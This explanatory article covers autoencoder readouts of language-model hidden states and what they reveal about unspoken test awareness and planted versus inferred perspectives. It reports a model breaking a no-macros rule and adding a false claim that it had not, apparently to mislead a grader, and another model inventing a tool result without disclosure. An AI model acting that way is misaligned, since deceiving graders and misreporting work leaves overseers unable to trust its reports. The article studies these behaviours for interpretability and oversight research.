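In one evaluation, set in a simulated office, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a description of its hidden state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

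That transcript shows a suspicion the model never voiced. Across the whole evaluation, though, the autoencoder detected test awareness less often than the model stated it. This was the only one of the 16 evaluations in which the model mentioned a test more than 5% of the time.

Sampling explains part of the shortfall. If a remark about testing takes up 30 of 3,000 tokens, the chance that 50 random tokens all miss it is about

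0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

But the researchers also looked at tokens right next to such remarks and found no expression of awareness in the descriptions there either. So the autoencoder can miss a suspicion that the model is about to write down or has just written down, and a low score on another evaluation is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

The percentages themselves depend on the number of tokens. Suppose each description independently has the same chance q of mentioning a test. A rate of 26% for 50 tokens then means

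1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰ = 0.26, so q ≈ 0.006.

With the same q, checking 5 tokens would give a rate of 3%, and checking 500 would give 95%, even though the model's belief would be the same. The real numbers would differ because descriptions from one transcript aren't independent. A score of 20% therefore does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time, or that it is 20% sure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

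Sometimes the model's behaviour gives independent evidence of a suspected perspective. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions of its hidden states mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, while the model's text mentioned no grader. The false line makes an intention to mislead more credible, though a careless mistake would look the same. In its assessment of the later model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found significant rates of reasoning about tests and grading that the model did not always voice.

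### Do planted tests predict ordinary performance?

When researchers plant a perspective in a model, they know the right answer, so they can check whether a readout method finds it or only produces a plausible story. They can also compare methods on equal terms. But a method that finds planted perspectives may not find others.

Training can make a planted perspective unusually easy to find. Narrow fine-tuning may shift a model's hidden states even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding that shift during generation can make the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. A suspicion that arises in one conversation leaves no such permanent shift. The planted motive was also the same everywhere, had a name, and came with thousands of words of documentation, whereas an inferred narrator may have none of these features.

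Bazzani and Mossing provide the most direct evidence that tests on planted material and tests on the model's own inferences can give different results. They tracked natural language autoencoders for Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds of training. The planted material was secret words and concepts that the researchers had added to the hidden states, and the inferences included a blogger's age and the period of a book. All scores improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the scores on planted material kept rising for most of the training, the score for a blogger's age stayed flat, and the score for a book's period fell. A researcher who used secret words to decide when to stop training would therefore have ended up with an autoencoder that was worse at recovering what the model had inferred about authors.

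The best way to read the hidden states also differed between tests. To save time, Bazzani and Mossing averaged them over stretches of text before describing them. This made secret words harder to find, because they appeared mostly in descriptions of the start of the assistant's turn. Averaging helped in a test where Qwen had to look up a record with a broken tool, invented the result and didn't disclose this. Signs that Qwen represented the result as invented, such as the phrase "mock license records", were spread across the whole invented passage.

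That second test shows how to get a known answer without planting one. The researchers knew the tool was broken, so they knew the record was false, although they didn't know whether Qwen represented it as false. Researchers can similarly find out whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer by removing the hint and running the model again. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a linear probe could detect from the hidden states of two models whether the hint had changed the answer. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read those descriptions recovered little of its effect.

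Such tests avoid the artificial strength of planted perspectives, but they work only for causes that a researcher can remove, such as a hint, which takes one edit to delete. Researchers can't remove a motive that a model acquired during training until they have found it.
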